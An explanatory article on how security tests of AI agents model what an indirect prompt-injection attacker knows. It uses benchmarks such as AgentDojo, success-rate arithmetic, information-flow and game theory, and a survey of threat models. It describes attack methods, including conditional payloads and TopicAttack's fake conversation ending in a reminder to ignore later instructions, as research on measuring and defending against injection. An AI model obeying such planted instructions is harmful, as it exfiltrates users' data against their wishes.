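# How AI security tests model what an attacker knows about the target

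## What an attacker can and cannot know about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. Most of those tasks involve reading material that other people wrote, such as emails, web pages, shared documents and code. Anyone who can write some of that material can put instructions in it, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The text or image the attacker plants is the payload.

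The attacker usually writes the payload in advance and never learns what the user asked for, which instructions the developer gave the model, which tools it could call or what other documents it had in view. Together these make up the deployment context, meaning everything the model sees or can use apart from the attacker's own content. People who test agents for this weakness have to decide how much of the deployment context their simulated attacker knows. Some testers reveal nearly all of it, others little more than an address, and the choice can change the risk they measure.

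### How an agent's input is put together

A language model works on one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text that software has turned into numbers. Everything the model is told about its current task is in that sequence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles it. The sequence starts with a system message from OpenAI's server, a list of tool definitions (each with a name, a description and its arguments) and general instructions for the model. Codex then adds a message about what the agent may do without asking permission, any standing instructions saved in configuration files, and a note of the current folder and command shell. The user's request comes last.

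The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call, such as a command to open a file. After a tool call, Codex runs the tool, appends the output to the sequence and sends the whole sequence back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request. Earlier turns of the conversation also stay in the sequence until it grows so long that Codex replaces them with a shorter substitute.

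Each item in the initial prompt has a role, ranked from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant. This ranking does not reliably stop a model from treating a stranger's email as an order, because the roles reach the model as markers inside the same sequence as the email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that nothing in the architecture separates a system instruction from the body of a retrieved email. The US standards agency NIST (2025) compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data.

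An outside attacker normally controls only part of what an agent's tools return. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) divides the agent's context into system and developer rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and observations from the environment. The attacker's content belongs to the observations. But OpenClaw, the agent tested with live email and chat accounts, gave messages from any member of a group chat the same role as the user's request, while it labeled tool outputs separately. Injections through group chat succeeded in all 15 cases with each of five models. Injections by email, which used different wordings for the same five goals, succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases.

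### A hostile email

Suppose an office worker, Maria, has an assistant that can search her mail and files, check her calendar and send messages. A stranger sends her an email containing an instruction for the assistant to forward a document to an outside address. Days later, Maria gives the assistant a task, and the software loads the email into the assistant's context along with other material.

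| Part of the context | What it holds | The sender's position |
|---|---|---|
| The payload | The hostile email | Knows every word |
| The user's identity | Maria's name, address and employer | Often knows it or can look it up |
| The product | Which assistant the company uses | May know it |
| Tools | Functions to search, read and send | Can guess that a send function exists, less easily its exact name |
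| Today's request | A summary, a reply, a search | Can guess likely requests, cannot see the real one |
| Instructions | The vendor's general prompt, the employer's custom rules | May find the vendor's part, cannot see the custom rules |
| Other documents and history | Private files, other mail, earlier conversation | Cannot see them |

What an attacker can know depends on the product and on who the attacker is. Anyone can read Codex's model-specific instructions in a public code repository, but the settings file on a user's machine is private. A colleague of Maria's knows her projects and habits. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) notes that some systems also treat internal mail as trusted, so a defence that restricts only untrusted sources lets the colleague's payload through.

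The most awkward gap in the attacker's knowledge is probably the user's current request, since it affects whether the payload counts as an attack at all. Chang and colleagues imagine a document with a sentence telling the reader to send the finished report to an address below. If the user has asked for a summary, the sentence is material to report, and an agent that obeys it has gone wrong. If the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. The attacker can allow for this uncertainty by making the payload conditional, so that it takes effect only if, say, the user asks to pay an invoice. The payload then fits that request better but has no effect when the user asks for anything else.

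The sender also can't be sure that the assistant will open the message. The probability that it does is the exposure, and *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that shows how testers can include it or leave it out. Contestants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message of its own. On the first two levels, the user asked for a summary of recent mail, which always included the hostile email. On the other two, the user asked about a topic, and the model saw the email only if it ranked among the ten most relevant. The organisers withheld the system prompt and the names of the mail tool and its arguments, and they added a random suffix to the tool's name so that nobody could guess it. But unlike Maria's stranger, contestants knew how the retrieval worked and which defences were running, and they learned which steps of each attempt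 had succeeded.

### Attacks by the user and attacks by a third party

NIST divides attacks on language models by who carries them out. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's primary user, who types into it. The attacker may want to override the developer's instructions or to get an answer the model was trained to refuse, and researchers call the second a jailbreak. In an indirect attack, a third party alters something the system will read, and the user is often the victim.

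A direct attacker can learn more than a third party can. Direct attackers write the request themselves, so they don't have to guess what it says, and they can read every reply and rephrase. A third party may see no replies at all. In the attack on Maria, the sender receives a document if it works and nothing if it fails. The sender learns little from a failure because it has many possible explanations. The assistant may never have opened the email, a filter may have removed it, the model may have ignored it, or the assistant may have had no way to send files.

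One attacker can combine the two positions. Maria's stranger could subscribe to the same assistant, practise the attack on their own account as an ordinary user, and then send the version that worked best. The stranger would then know a good deal about the model but nothing about Maria's files or her request.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes the kind of attacker that a test or defence is designed for. Researchers commonly specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. *ARGUS* (2025), a study of injections hidden in images, video and audio, assumes an attacker who wants to make an application depart from the user's instructions, for example by opening a risky link, and who can tamper with outside data that the application reads. The attacker knows what any regular user would know, including the data sources, the public interfaces and the model's sampling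 settings, but does not know the system prompt or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

The traditional terms for an attacker's knowledge come from attacks on classifiers. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can perhaps only send queries, and grey-box when the attacker's knowledge falls in between. These terms fit an image classifier well because there is little to know apart from the model, but an agent also has a user, a task and a mailbox that an attacker might know about.

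Hofer and colleagues therefore describe the attacker along two independent axes, model access and instance knowledge. An attacker with the model's weights can compute how each change of wording shifts its output, while one with only query access can send inputs and read the replies. An attacker with neither can still send a malicious email. Instance knowledge is what the attacker knows about the particular deployment under attack. In their single-task setting, the attacker knows the exact request and the state of the environment, including file names and recipients' addresses, and tunes the payload to them. In their task-universal setting, the attacker does not know the request and tunes one payload on a sample of representative tasks, hoping it will also work on the real one.

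An attacker can know a lot about an agent's task and tools but little about its model, or the reverse. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of automated attacks on production agents, assumes the attacker can see the task context, the public tool interface and any exposed workspace files, but not the model's internals or its private instructions. Someone who downloads an open-weights model and attacks strangers who use it can inspect the model's internals but doesn't know the strangers' tasks, tools or files.

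Readers can infer very little about an attacker's instance knowledge from the label "black-box" alone, because papers use it differently. In *ARGUS* it means that the attacker lacks the system prompt. Hofer and colleagues apply it only to the model, and even their black-box attacker knows the prompt templates and tool definitions. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows its design.

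### AgentDojo

Several experiments on attacker knowledge use the test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates four workplaces: an office suite with mail, calendar and cloud storage, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has invented data and between 11 and 28 tools that read or change it. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and it pairs each task with every goal in the same workplace. This gives 240 pairs in the office suite (40 tasks and 6 goals), 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking, for a total of 629 security cases.

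In an office test, for example, the user might ask how many appointments they have on a certain day, while the attacker wants the agent to find a security code in the inbox and mail it to an outside address. AgentDojo stores the sequence of tool calls that solves each user task and uses it to work out which data the agent will need to read. It then puts the payload into slots in that data, such as the description of a calendar event. After the agent has worked through the task, one short program inspects the state of the simulated workplace to see whether the mail with the code went out, and another checks whether the user got a correct answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a payload that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

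The test produces three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing what the attacker wants. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks with no attack present and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases. Cohere's Command R+ did so in only 1% of cases, but it also completed just 25% of user tasks with no attack present. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has redirected them, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of low capability.

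The attacker in AgentDojo is oddly well informed about some things and ignorant of others. The standard payload addresses the model by name and is signed with the user's name, and a wrong guess at either makes it considerably less effective. AgentDojo also places the payload where the agent has to look to complete the user's task, so an agent that does its job is almost certain to see it. This placement depends on the user's request, but the wording around the attacker's goal does not and is the same in every case. Each case also starts with no earlier conversation.

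### What an attack success rate depends on

An attack success rate is the number of successful cases divided by the total, and each choice in the set-up can change it, including the mix of cases. *SecOPD* (2026), a study of training models against injection, uses a version of AgentDojo with 949 cases. All 320 added cases are in the office suite, which raises that suite's share of the total from 38% to 59%. The share in the Slack suite, where attacks on GPT-4o had succeeded 92% of the time, falls from 17% to 11%. An agent that behaved exactly as before within each suite could therefore get a different overall rate.

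The weighting of channels has the same effect. In *LivePI*, Zhao and colleagues report a total rate of 27% for GPT-5.3-Codex, counting each of 169 cases once. Weighting their five rows equally (group chat, email, local documents, repository links and public code snippets) gives 51% for the same runs. The true rate depends on how often an agent encounters hostile text through each channel, which a benchmark's case counts don't measure.

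The rule for counting a success also affects which attacker a result describes. *Render Before Reading* (2026) evaluates a defence that turns text into images. Its static AgentDojo test covers 130 pairs of task and goal with seven payload templates each, and a pair counts as broken if any of the seven works. If each template succeeded 10% of the time, independently of the rest, the reported rate would be 52%. Real templates tend to fail together, so the gap between the two rates would be smaller, but a best-of-seven rate still describes an attacker who gets several tries or knows in advance which template to pick.

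Low attack success rates need the same scrutiny. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed a simple filter between the agent and its tools, and the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o fell from 58% to zero. They took this partly as evidence that the test's attacks are weak, and then built attacks that adapt to the defence. They also found that Agent Security Bench, another popular test, can overstate attack success because it counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless. Adding more test cases would not necessarily help. Chang and colleagues sorted nine benchmarks by nine properties of the attack and its setting, and found that 13% of the possible pairings of categories appear in none of them.

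*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem for jailbreaks, and its argument also applies to attacks on agents. A success rate estimates a probability, which has no definite meaning until the testers specify what counts as success, which distribution of attacker goals they sample from, and the conditions the attacker works under, including the attacker's resources and information. The paper likens comparing rates measured under different conditions to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would make both rates more precise but would not improve the comparison.

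An attack's success rate therefore has to be defined partly by what the attacker knows. AgentDojo's standard figure estimates how often a generic payload works when the agent is practically certain to read it and the sender has both names right. Maria's stranger would need to lower that figure to account for the chance that the assistant never opens the email, and for every wrong guess about what it finds there.

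## Expressing the attacker's uncertainty in numbers

A tester can describe what Maria's stranger doesn't know by listing the deployment contexts in which the agent might read the payload and giving each one a probability. For a payload d and a context c, S(d,c) is the probability that the payload achieves the attacker's goal if the agent reads it in that context. S is a probability because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same payload can work on one run and fail on the next.

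### The uninformed and the informed attacker

An uninformed attacker has to choose one payload without knowing the context. The best choice is the payload with the highest average success, counting each context in proportion to its probability. If E stands for that average, the uninformed attacker's best result is

U = max over d of E[S(d,c)].

An informed attacker learns the context first and then picks the payload that works best in it. The informed attacker's average result is

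I = E[max over d of S(d,c)].

I is never smaller than U. In each context c, any payload d does at most as well as the best payload for that context, so averaging over contexts gives E[S(d,c)] ≤ I. This holds for the payload that achieves U, so U ≤ I. The two are equal only if a single payload is best in every context that can occur. The difference, I − U, is the value of context knowledge.

U is a generous estimate of what an ignorant attacker can do. It assumes the attacker doesn't know which context will come up but does know how likely each one is and how well every payload works in it. A stranger who copies a payload from a web forum will usually do worse.

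### An example with three requests

Suppose Maria's next request to her assistant is equally likely to be for a summary, a reply or a search. The stranger has one payload tailored to each of these requests and one general payload.

| Payload | Summary | Reply | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to a summary | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Tailored to a reply | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
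| Tailored to a search | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| General | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

An informed attacker always sends the matching payload and succeeds with probability 0.60. An uninformed attacker does best with the general payload, which succeeds with probability 0.30. The value of context knowledge is the difference, 0.30, which is half of the informed attacker's success probability.

Now suppose the attacker learns only whether the request is a summary. One time in three it is, and the tailored payload succeeds with probability 0.6. Otherwise the request is a reply or a search, and the attacker can't tell which. A payload tailored to either one then succeeds with an average probability of 0.35, which beats the general payload's 0.30. The overall success probability is 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.35, or about 0.43. This attacker never uses the general payload, even though the request usually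 remains uncertain.

Knowing a user's request helps an attacker less when the user is predictable. If Maria asks for a summary half the time and makes each of the other two requests a quarter of the time, the summary payload averages 0.35 and replaces the general one as the best choice for an attacker who doesn't know her request. If she asks for a summary 80% of the time, it averages 0.50, and learning the day's request would add only 0.10.

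### Partial information

Security theorists study the same calculation under the name "quantitative information flow", which measures how much a system's visible behaviour helps an adversary seeking a secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the analyst specify the adversary's benefit from each guess, so a partly correct guess can also count. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) gives the formulas for a finite set of secrets and actions. Its measure of vulnerability before any leak equals U if the secret is the deployment context, the action is a payload and the benefit is S(d,c).

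A clue is anything the attacker can observe that depends on the context. Let P(c) be the probability of context c and p(y|c) the probability of seeing clue y in that context. The attacker picks the best payload for each clue, with an average result of

sum over y of [max over d of the sum over c of P(c) p(y|c) S(d,c)].

This always lies between U and I. It is at least U because the attacker can ignore the clue and send the general payload, and at most I because no payload can beat the best one for the actual context. The increase over U is the additive leakage. If the clue reveals the whole context, the additive leakage equals the value of context knowledge.

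A clue can be too unreliable to help the stranger. If the stranger guesses Maria's request correctly 70% of the time, sending the matching payload succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the guess is right 38% of the time, which is better than chance, that probability falls to 0.29, so the stranger should still send the general payload.

Clues can't always be ranked by usefulness. Américo and colleagues describe a theorem by which one clue is at least as useful as another, whatever the adversary's aims and prior beliefs, exactly when someone could produce the second by degrading the first without looking at the secret again. The exact wording of Maria's request is always at least as useful as its type, since the attacker can work out the type from the wording. But nobody could work out her tool list from her request, or her request from her tool list, so which of them helps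 more depends on the payloads available. The label "grey-box" covers both an attacker who knows her request and one who knows her tool list, so it can't be used to rank them.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark that uses one stock payload measures that payload's average success over the test cases. U is the highest average that any payload can achieve, so the result is a lower bound on U for the tested contexts, apart from sampling error. Testers can't know how far the result falls below U unless they also look for better payloads. In the example, testers whose stock payload was the one for searches would report 0.27, when an uninformed attacker could get 0.30.

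Testers who optimise a separate payload for each case estimate something closer to I. Hofer and colleagues maximise the probability of a chosen output in one case in their single-task setting, and the sum of such probabilities over many cases in their task-universal setting. A single-task result can exceed U, as 0.60 exceeds 0.30 in the example, and would then overstate what a stranger could do with one attempt.

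In practice, however, a poor search for tailored payloads can do worse than a good search for a general one. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on the small open model Qwen3-4B, universal attacks succeeded slightly more often than tailored ones (45.2% against 44.6%). This could not happen if the searches were perfect and the measurements exact.

Picking the best of several templates for each case, as in *Render Before Reading*, also moves a result from U towards I. Picking the single template with the best average avoids this, but luck will somewhat inflate its score if the testers choose and score it on the same cases. Scoring it on new cases removes that inflation.

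An unrepresentative set of contexts biases the estimates for both attackers. The example shows this if the summary payload's success rate when Maria asks for a summary is changed to 0.9 and everything else stays the same. With equally likely requests, the uninformed attacker now does best with the summary payload and succeeds at a rate of 0.37, while the informed attacker succeeds at 0.70. A benchmark that draws half its cases from summaries and a quarter from each of the other requests would put these rates at 0.50 and 0.75. Both estimates are too high, and the gap between them, which is the value of knowing the context, is too low, at 0.25 instead of 0.33.

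Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, prove a limit on this kind of error. The error in U is at most the distance between the benchmark's probabilities and the true ones, multiplied by the largest gap between any one payload's success rates in two contexts. The distance is the largest difference between the chances that the two sets of probabilities give to any group of contexts. Here it is 1/6, because the benchmark gives summaries a chance of 1/2 and the true chance is 1/3. The largest gap in success rates is 0.8, so the limit is about 0.13, which the error in the example reaches. A payload that works equally well in every context has no such error, but testers would need to try it in many different contexts to know that it does.

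### Exposure

The figures so far assume that the agent always reads the payload. If it reads only 20% of the stranger's emails, the general payload succeeds against 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of targets, and even the informed attacker succeeds against only 12%.

This multiplication is valid only if exposure is unrelated to success. Suppose that, in the original table, the assistant opens the email in 60% of summaries and never for a reply or a search. Average exposure is still 20%, and the general payload still succeeds against 6% of targets, but the summary payload now succeeds against 12% because it is the right payload whenever the assistant reads the email. The uninformed attacker does as well as the informed one, so the value of context knowledge is zero.

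An attacker should therefore write the payload for the requests that will lead the agent to read it, which may be a small and predictable share of all user requests. Testers face a similar problem when they choose test cases. If they tested every payload against a broad sample of requests and then multiplied by average exposure, they would miss the advantage of the summary payload.

### Many targets and repeated attempts

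An attacker who doesn't care which victim is hit can make up for a low success rate by attacking more targets. If the stranger tries 50 independent targets with a 6% chance of success on each, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 5%. The stranger therefore has about a 95% chance of at least one success and can expect three on average. Two targets at 6% give nearly the same chance of a success as one target at 12%, so for this attacker, learning one victim's context helps about as much as adding one more target. An attacker who needs Maria's files in particular can't compensate by adding targets.

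The calculation depends heavily on the targets being independent. Suppose that all 50 targets use an assistant with the same filter, that the filter has an even chance of blocking every copy of the payload, and that the payload succeeds against 12% of targets if the filter lets it through. The average success rate is still 6%, and the expected number of successes is still three. But the chance of at least one success falls from 95% to about 50%, because half the time the filter blocks every copy. When the filter fails, the attacker can expect six successes. The two situations have the same average success rate, but the vendor would probably want to prepare for them differently.

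Repeated attempts on one target raise a similar problem. If Maria makes the same request on three days and the assistant reads a copy of the general payload each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, if the outcomes are otherwise independent. Sending each of the three tailored payloads once raises the chance slightly, to 68%, because one of them is sure to match. An ignorant attacker with three attempts can therefore do better than an informed attacker with one. But if a rate of 0.3 means that the general payload always works under 30% of system prompts and never under the rest, sending it to the same target again does not improve the attacker's chances.

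Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect in jailbreaks. They gave 100 harmful prompts to Meta's Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses to each prompt at each of many settings. The average chance of success per try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. The researchers also calculated that a prompt with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number of responses per prompt in one published jailbreak evaluation.

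Attacks on agents show the same gap between average success and coverage. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' tailored and universal attacks had almost equal success rates, 4.5% and 4.7%. Over four separate attempts, however, the tailored attacks broke about 14% of cases at least once and the universal ones 30%, because the tailored successes were concentrated in fewer cases. The four-attempt figures matter more to a vendor estimating how many customers are at risk from a persistent attacker.

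### Worst-case analysis

Averaging requires a probability for every context, and testers may have no good source for these probabilities. Worst-case analysis requires only the list of contexts and the success rates. A cautious defender looks for the highest value of S(d,c) in the table, which is 0.60 in the original example. A cautious attacker chooses the payload whose lowest success rate is highest, which is the general payload because it succeeds at a rate of at least 0.30 in every context.

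The drawback of worst-case figures is that a single context can determine them. If the testers add a context in which the assistant has no tool for sending anything, no payload can guarantee the attacker a success rate above zero, even if that context occurs once in a million requests. If they add an equally rare context in which the assistant has no defences, the defender's worst case rises to nearly 1. Neither addition would change the average success rate much. Worst-case figures are therefore better for deciding whether a system is safe under every allowed configuration than for estimating how many attacks will succeed.

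Alvim and colleagues compare averages with maxima for partial information too. A defender can average the attacker's success over everything a clue might reveal, or consider only the most damaging possibility. For the clue about whether Maria wants a summary, the average is 0.43 and the maximum is 0.60. A defender who must promise every user a minimum level of protection needs the maximum.

### Games in which both sides choose

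Both methods treat the context as fixed, but a vendor can change the system prompt, restrict tools or add a filter, and an attacker can try to anticipate those changes. Game theory analyses the vendor's and attacker's choices together. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) does this for intruders in ordinary computer networks. It compares an attacker who sees the defences, one who only has beliefs about them, and one who has no information.

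In a small example, a defender can guard one of four points in a network. Two short routes to the target each succeed with probability 0.80 if unguarded, and a longer one with probability 0.35. An attacker who sees the guard takes an unguarded short route and succeeds with probability 0.80. An attacker who considers all four guard positions equally likely picks one short route and succeeds with probability 0.60 on average. The difference of 0.20 is the value of knowing the defence. A defender who can predict the attacker's route can guard it and cut the success rate to zero.

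Kouam and Rass prove that a defence designed around the attacker's beliefs does at least as well on average as one designed for an attacker who sees everything, but only if those beliefs follow the distribution that the defender assumed. They justify this assumption by supposing that the defender shapes the attacker's beliefs through deception, so the guarantee does not cover a vendor who merely hopes that attackers are ignorant.

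The benefit of randomising a system's configuration also depends on secrecy. Suppose the three columns of the table are three configurations of an assistant, and the vendor picks one at random for each session. An attacker who knows only the odds gets 0.30, while one who sees the chosen configuration gets 0.60, the same as if the vendor had not randomised. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) states the general result that randomisation can help a defender only because the attacker responds to the odds and not to the configuration currently in use.

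*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proposes a model for a defender who isn't sure whether the attacker can observe the defence. In the model, the attacker has a fixed probability of seeing the defender's strategy (the odds of picking each defence). If the same idea is applied to Maria's request, a 10% chance that the attacker knows it gives an overall success rate of 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33.

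The standard model of hidden information in game theory is the Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Each player has a type, meaning private information such as a vendor's system prompt or an attacker's goal. A prior gives the probability of each combination of types, and in equilibrium every type of each player responds as well as possible to the other player's strategy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes white-box, black-box and grey-box attacks as games of this sort. A white-box attacker moves after seeing the defender's choice, while a black-box attacker moves without seeing it. A grey-box attacker sees the choice but not some of the private information behind it, and averages over beliefs about that information. This average has the same form as U, with the attacker's beliefs in place of the true frequencies.

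A Bayesian game assumes that both players know the prior and know that the other knows it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* calls this unrealistic in security, since a defender seldom knows the attacker's aims or beliefs. It recommends adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender forecasts the attack by simulation. For Maria's stranger, the tester would draw an attacker at random, with a set of beliefs about her requests, and work out which payload that attacker would send. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each payload. In the original example, an attacker who gives any one request more than a 40% chance sends the payload tailored to it, and the rest send the general one. If the requests are equally likely, the overconfident attackers succeed only 27% of the time, less often than if they had sent the general payload.

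The simulation has no natural stopping point, because what an attacker believes about a vendor's defences depends on how the attacker thinks the vendor reasons about attackers, and so on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* stops at the level where the defender has no more information and assigns a deliberately vague distribution there. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) divides the remaining uncertainty into three types. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the outcome once both sides have acted, such as the model's random choice of words. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the opponent's aims, beliefs and abilities. Concept uncertainty concerns how the opponent reasons, for example whether an attacker optimises the attack or just pastes in a stock payload.

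Recent work on language models uses games with and without priors. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) studies attacks spread over a sequence of prompts. Its attacker chooses the malicious type, so the game needs no prior over types, though the paper notes that drawing the type at random from a fixed prior would also give a game with a well-defined value. *CoER* (2026) models indirect prompt injection as a game in which neither side sees the full state. Its attacker cannot read the agent's private instructions or reasoning, but writes the payload while the agent is working, after seeing the agent's public actions and the text around the injection point. Maria's stranger wrote the email days earlier and saw none of this, so results against *CoER*'s attacker should lie closer to I than the stranger's results could.

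| Method | What it needs | Result in the original example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over contexts | Success rates and the probability of each context | 0.30 uninformed, 0.60 informed |
| Worst case | Success rates and a complete list of contexts | At most 0.60, and the attacker can guarantee 0.30 |
| Bayesian game | Both sides' options and aims, and a prior over their private information | Depends on the beliefs (0.33 if the attacker has a 10% chance of knowing the request) |

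### Where the probabilities could come from

A risk estimate may need both the attacker's beliefs about the possible contexts, which determine the payload the attacker sends, and the true frequencies of those contexts, which determine how often the payload works. Kouam and Rass keep the two separate by computing the attacker's plan from beliefs and then scoring it against the real defences. A benchmark's mix of cases often reflects neither, because its designers may have chosen the cases for variety or convenience.

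A vendor's best source for the true frequencies is probably its own usage logs, sampled from sessions in which the agent read outside content. Independent testers usually lack those logs, but they could survey users or use figures from similar products, and then check how much the result changes under other plausible frequencies.

Attackers can build a prior from public information. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) studies an attacker who controls one of many product reviews that a model will summarise. The attacker knows the type of task but not the instruction, the other reviews, their number or their order. The method gives public facts about the product to a language model, which writes a stand-in instruction and reviews. It then searches for a payload with a low average loss over random selections and orderings of those reviews. The loss is a score that falls as the attacker's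 chosen response becomes more likely. Expectation over transformation, a method for making adversarial images, similarly averages over random changes to a picture.

The last step in *ObliInjection* is to test the best candidate payloads on a separate set of stand-in reviews and pick the one that succeeds most often. Wang and colleagues found that the payload with the lowest loss was not always the most successful, which they attribute to random variation in the samples. The lowest-loss payload can also be less successful because the loss is based on the logarithm of a probability, which gives heavy weight to near-certain failures. Once the stranger knows that Maria doesn't want a summary, the payload tailored to a reply has the higher average success (0.35 against 0.30), but an attacker who minimised the loss would pick the general payload, which has the lower average loss (1.20 against 1.41).

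Expert judgement is another source. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016), a specialist assigns a probability to each type of attacker. Some of these probabilities are easy to assign, such as zero for attackers who exploit a kind of database the application never uses. The paper still calls it a strong assumption that anyone can specify the whole distribution accurately.

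If testers have no such source and treat all contexts as equally likely, the probabilities depend on how they list the contexts. Splitting Maria's summaries into summaries of one email and summaries of a whole inbox makes four contexts, which raises the total probability of a summary from one third to one half. The uninformed attacker's best result then rises from 0.30 to 0.35, although nothing about Maria or her assistant has changed. Testers who publish each payload's success rate in each context, and not only the average, let readers redo the calculation with their own probabilities.

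## What published threat models assume, and why

Every published attack success rate depends on what the testers let their simulated attacker know, and recent papers make very different choices. *TopicAttack* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows only the document that will carry the payload. This attacker doesn't know the application's model, system prompt or defences, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, or what the user will ask. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SAVOR, whose attacker reads the user's instruction before writing the payload. This attacker also knows the agent's public role and the name and description of the tool that the attacker wants it to misuse.

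Other threat models fall between these two or leave much unstated. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker that starts with the user's request and studies a record of each failed attempt. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 37 applications, 30 of them built on real system prompts, against an attacker who doesn't know the system instructions, the implementation or the model. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test of injection, data leaks and tool misuse, lists what the attacker can write to and can't edit, but not what the attacker knows. In the table, "unstated" means the threat model doesn't address the point.

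| Source | Model | System prompt | Tools | User's request | Surrounding documents | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TopicAttack* | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Only the altered document | Hidden |
| Cui and colleagues | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| AgentDojo's standard attack | Name known | Not used | Not used | Affects placement, not wording | Not used in the wording | Not used |
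| Hofer and colleagues, universal | Weights or replies | Templates known | Known | Sample of typical tasks | Samples only | Unstated |
| Hofer and colleagues, tailored | Weights or replies | Templates known | Known | Known | Known | Unstated |
| Hou and colleagues (SAVOR) | Internals hidden at test time | Public role only | The targeted tool | Known | Hidden | Practised against beforehand |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Replies | Hidden | Seen in use | Known | Seen after each attempt | Hidden |
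| *Agent Hacks Agents* | Identity known, internals hidden | Hidden | Public interface | Known | Exposed workspace files | Hidden |
| *AgentSecBench* | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the attacker knows the user's request. SAVOR, AutoPI and *Agent Hacks Agents* all hide the system prompt from the attacker and reveal the request. Maria's stranger would probably know the system prompt but not the request, since the vendor's general prompt may be public and her request is not. The papers' habit may come from the older meaning of "black-box", which covers the target's inner workings but not its user.

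Damianakis and Psounis chose such a strong attacker to find out whether any technique still works on models that resist stock payloads. An attacker with the request and many attempts is best placed to do that. They say that a real attacker rarely knows the target deployment and risks detection with every failure, so their figures favour the attacker and are not estimates of the risk in the wild. On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, their attacker eventually broke more than 70% of the AgentDojo scenarios. That figure is closer to the informed attacker's I, with retries added, than to U, so Maria's employer can't use it to estimate how often a stranger's single email would work.

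*TopicAttack* replaces the missing request with a guess that people who retrieve a document usually ask about its subject. A language model writes a fake five-turn conversation that starts on that subject and gradually moves towards the attacker's instruction, so that the instruction seems to follow naturally. A closing reminder tells the target to ignore any later instructions. In one test against Llama3-8B with StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data, the attack succeeded in 98.7% of 900 cases, while the best of five older attacks reached 16.7%. Knowing the request could have raised the success rate in that test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model is small by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about current products, but it shows that an attacker who doesn't know the request can do almost as well as one who does.

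### Labels for attacker knowledge

Chang and colleagues' taxonomy of November 2026 is the most detailed recent scheme for describing injections, and none of its nine dimensions records what the attacker knows. Chang and colleagues ask whether:

- the payload arrives through a trusted source
- the attacker splits it across several inputs
- the user can see it
- a reader could understand it without decoding
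- it takes effect only under a condition
- it changes the agent's lasting memory or settings
- it concerns the same topic as the request
- it changes which actions the agent takes or only their content
- it lets the user's task finish

The taxonomy includes a dimension only if it affects which defences apply. It leaves out attacker knowledge because a defence has access to the payload but not to what its author knew. If two attackers send the same words to the same agent, both attacks get the same labels, even if one attacker had read the request and the other had guessed it. The labels are therefore useful for choosing a defence but not for estimating how likely the attack was to arise.

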